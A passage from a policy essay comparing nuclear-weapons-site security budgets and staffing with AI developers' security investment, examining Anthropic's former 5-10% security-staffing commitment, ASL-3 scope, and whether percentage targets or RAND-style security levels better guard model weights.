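Scaling the $513 million of NNSA spending to the same developer therefore suggests a security budget of $43 million based on headcount, $150 million based on spending excluding computing, or $500 million based on total spending.

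The per-person figures are probably too low for a leading AI developer, because some security costs don't depend on headcount. A company with 500 employees and a very capable model would attract the same attackers as one with 5,000. It would also have to pay its security engineers AI-company salaries.

Staffing is another option. NNSA's 2,200 guards equal about 3.7% of the people at its sites. NNSA doesn't publish a count of its other security staff, but its budget allows a rough estimate:

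1. The sites' cybersecurity money includes about $129 million for staff. At $200,000 each, that pays for roughly 650 people.
2. Information security, personnel security, material accounting and planning received $344 million. If half to all of it pays for staff, that is another 860 to 1,720 people.
3. Together with the guards, this gives 3,700 to 4,600 people, or 6 to 8% of the workforce. Without the guards it is 2.5 to 4%.

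The mix of security jobs matters as much as the total. The DOE Office of Science has nearly 550 physical security professionals and 170 cyber professionals across its ten laboratories and three federal facilities. Cyber staff therefore make up less than a quarter of these professionals, even though the laboratories do mostly open research. A company that keeps its main assets on computers would probably have a mix closer to the reverse.

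### What Anthropic has disclosed

The staffing range comes from the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025. The policy is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic expected its third level of security, ASL-3, to require "roughly 5-10% of employees" in security and security-adjacent work. The same month, it reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in such roles, just inside the range.

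That commitment no longer stands. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect on 8 July 2026 has no staffing figure. Anthropic says in the policy that it found specific lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models and now prefers to set out what a developer should be able to show about its risks. One official is still responsible for allocating "sufficient resources" to carry out the policy, but no amount is given. Anthropic also promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, so dropping the number doesn't mean that it cut its security staff.

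Anthropic's 5.2% is hard to compare with NNSA's figures because Anthropic did not define "security-adjacent" and it is unclear whether the count included guards. If it didn't, Anthropic had a larger fraction of its staff in security than the weapons sites, where the estimate excluding guards is 2.5 to 4%. That difference could disappear if "security-adjacent" covered engineers who spend only part of their time on security.

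A share of staff is also different from a share of spending. At the invented developer, 5.2% of the workforce is 260 people. If each costs $500,000 a year, together they cost $130 million, which is 2.2% of spending excluding computing but only 0.65% of all spending. Software, equipment and outside testing would add to this cost.

ASL-3 also has a more modest goal than security at the weapons sites. It is meant to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not state programs that target Anthropic specifically or employees with lasting access to systems that process the weights. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that defending against such attackers would take more investment in security than it had made. The 5.2% therefore reflects staffing for a level of protection that excludes the threat behind the comparison with nuclear weapons.

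That risk report's section on securing weights describes ten notable controls, including hardware keys and a rule that a second employee must approve access, but gives no figure for security staff or spending. So Anthropic's main documents on the subject contain no figure to compare with the 2.5%. Its old staffing share can't be used as an estimate for OpenAI, Google or Meta, which may count security work differently.

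Secrecy is a reasonable explanation for some of the gaps. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's safety goals, omits some details, partly so that attackers don't learn too much about its current protections. But an attacker would learn much less from one annual total than from the list of controls Anthropic already publishes. DOE publishes the security budget of every weapons site, with a national breakdown by type, and evidently considers the risk acceptable.

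### Whether to use a percentage at all

A board, an insurer or a regulator can check a percentage without learning how the defenses work, and the spending it requires rises as the company grows. A percentage can also reveal neglect. If the invented developer spent $10 million a year on security, that would be 0.05% of its total spending, or 0.17% of its spending excluding computing. Either share would be far below a weapons laboratory's.

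A minimum could also help if developers underinvest. According to RAND, the authorities behind the security rules in other high-risk industries believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. The same could easily be true of AI, since a stolen model may harm many people who have no contract with its developer. But the rules RAND studied enforce common security standards, so they don't support a spending target in particular.

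NNSA bases its security budget on site security plans and DOE's threat requirements, so it doesn't start from a percentage either. The 6.1% is calculated afterward and depends partly on what else NNSA is buying that year. A developer that adopted the figure would be copying the result of decisions about plutonium, aging alarms and new factories, none of which apply to it.

Spending also doesn't measure protection. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* disputes whether the company met its own standard. The argument depends on who counts as an insider, not on the number of security staff. Anthropic's policy promised less protection against insiders, and the critic contends that this exception can't cover employees of Amazon or Google, whose computers Anthropic uses. If that is right, a company can meet its staffing target and still miss the standard the staff were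 supposed to achieve.

A target would also encourage relabeling. A developer could raise its percentage by moving fraud prevention, content filters or routine code review into its security budget, much as NNSA's new security line in FY2001 consisted mostly of money already in the account. Auditors could limit this by agreeing on a common definition, but until they did, the percentages wouldn't mean much.

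A percentage based on 2026 budgets could also become too high or too low within a few years, because AI helps both defenders and attackers. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude to help review routine code changes. If AI makes defense cheaper, a falling share could be a good sign. But IFP, a think tank that has proposed a national effort to secure AI systems, expects AI models to make less well-resourced attackers more dangerous.

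The main alternative is to set security requirements and let each developer work out the cost. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach, defining five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The lowest should stop amateurs and untargeted attacks. The highest, SL5, should stop the most capable state organizations, which AI Frontiers describes as having more than 1,000 people. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns SL5 into requirements for AI data centers. Anthropic's current policy uses the same levels. It recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4 for some of the most dangerous capabilities, but does not commit Anthropic to doing so alone.

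Requirements also deal better with the fact that only part of a company needs the strictest protection. Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 would not mean putting a whole company inside a sealed facility, because most employees don't need direct access to the weights of the most advanced models. The cost would depend heavily on how many people need that access. One developer might need to give it to 50 people and another to 1,000, even if their total spending were the same.

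A developer's security spending is more informative once it has chosen a security level. If two developers of similar size claim to meet SL4 but one spends five times as much on security as the other, an auditor has good reason to ask why.
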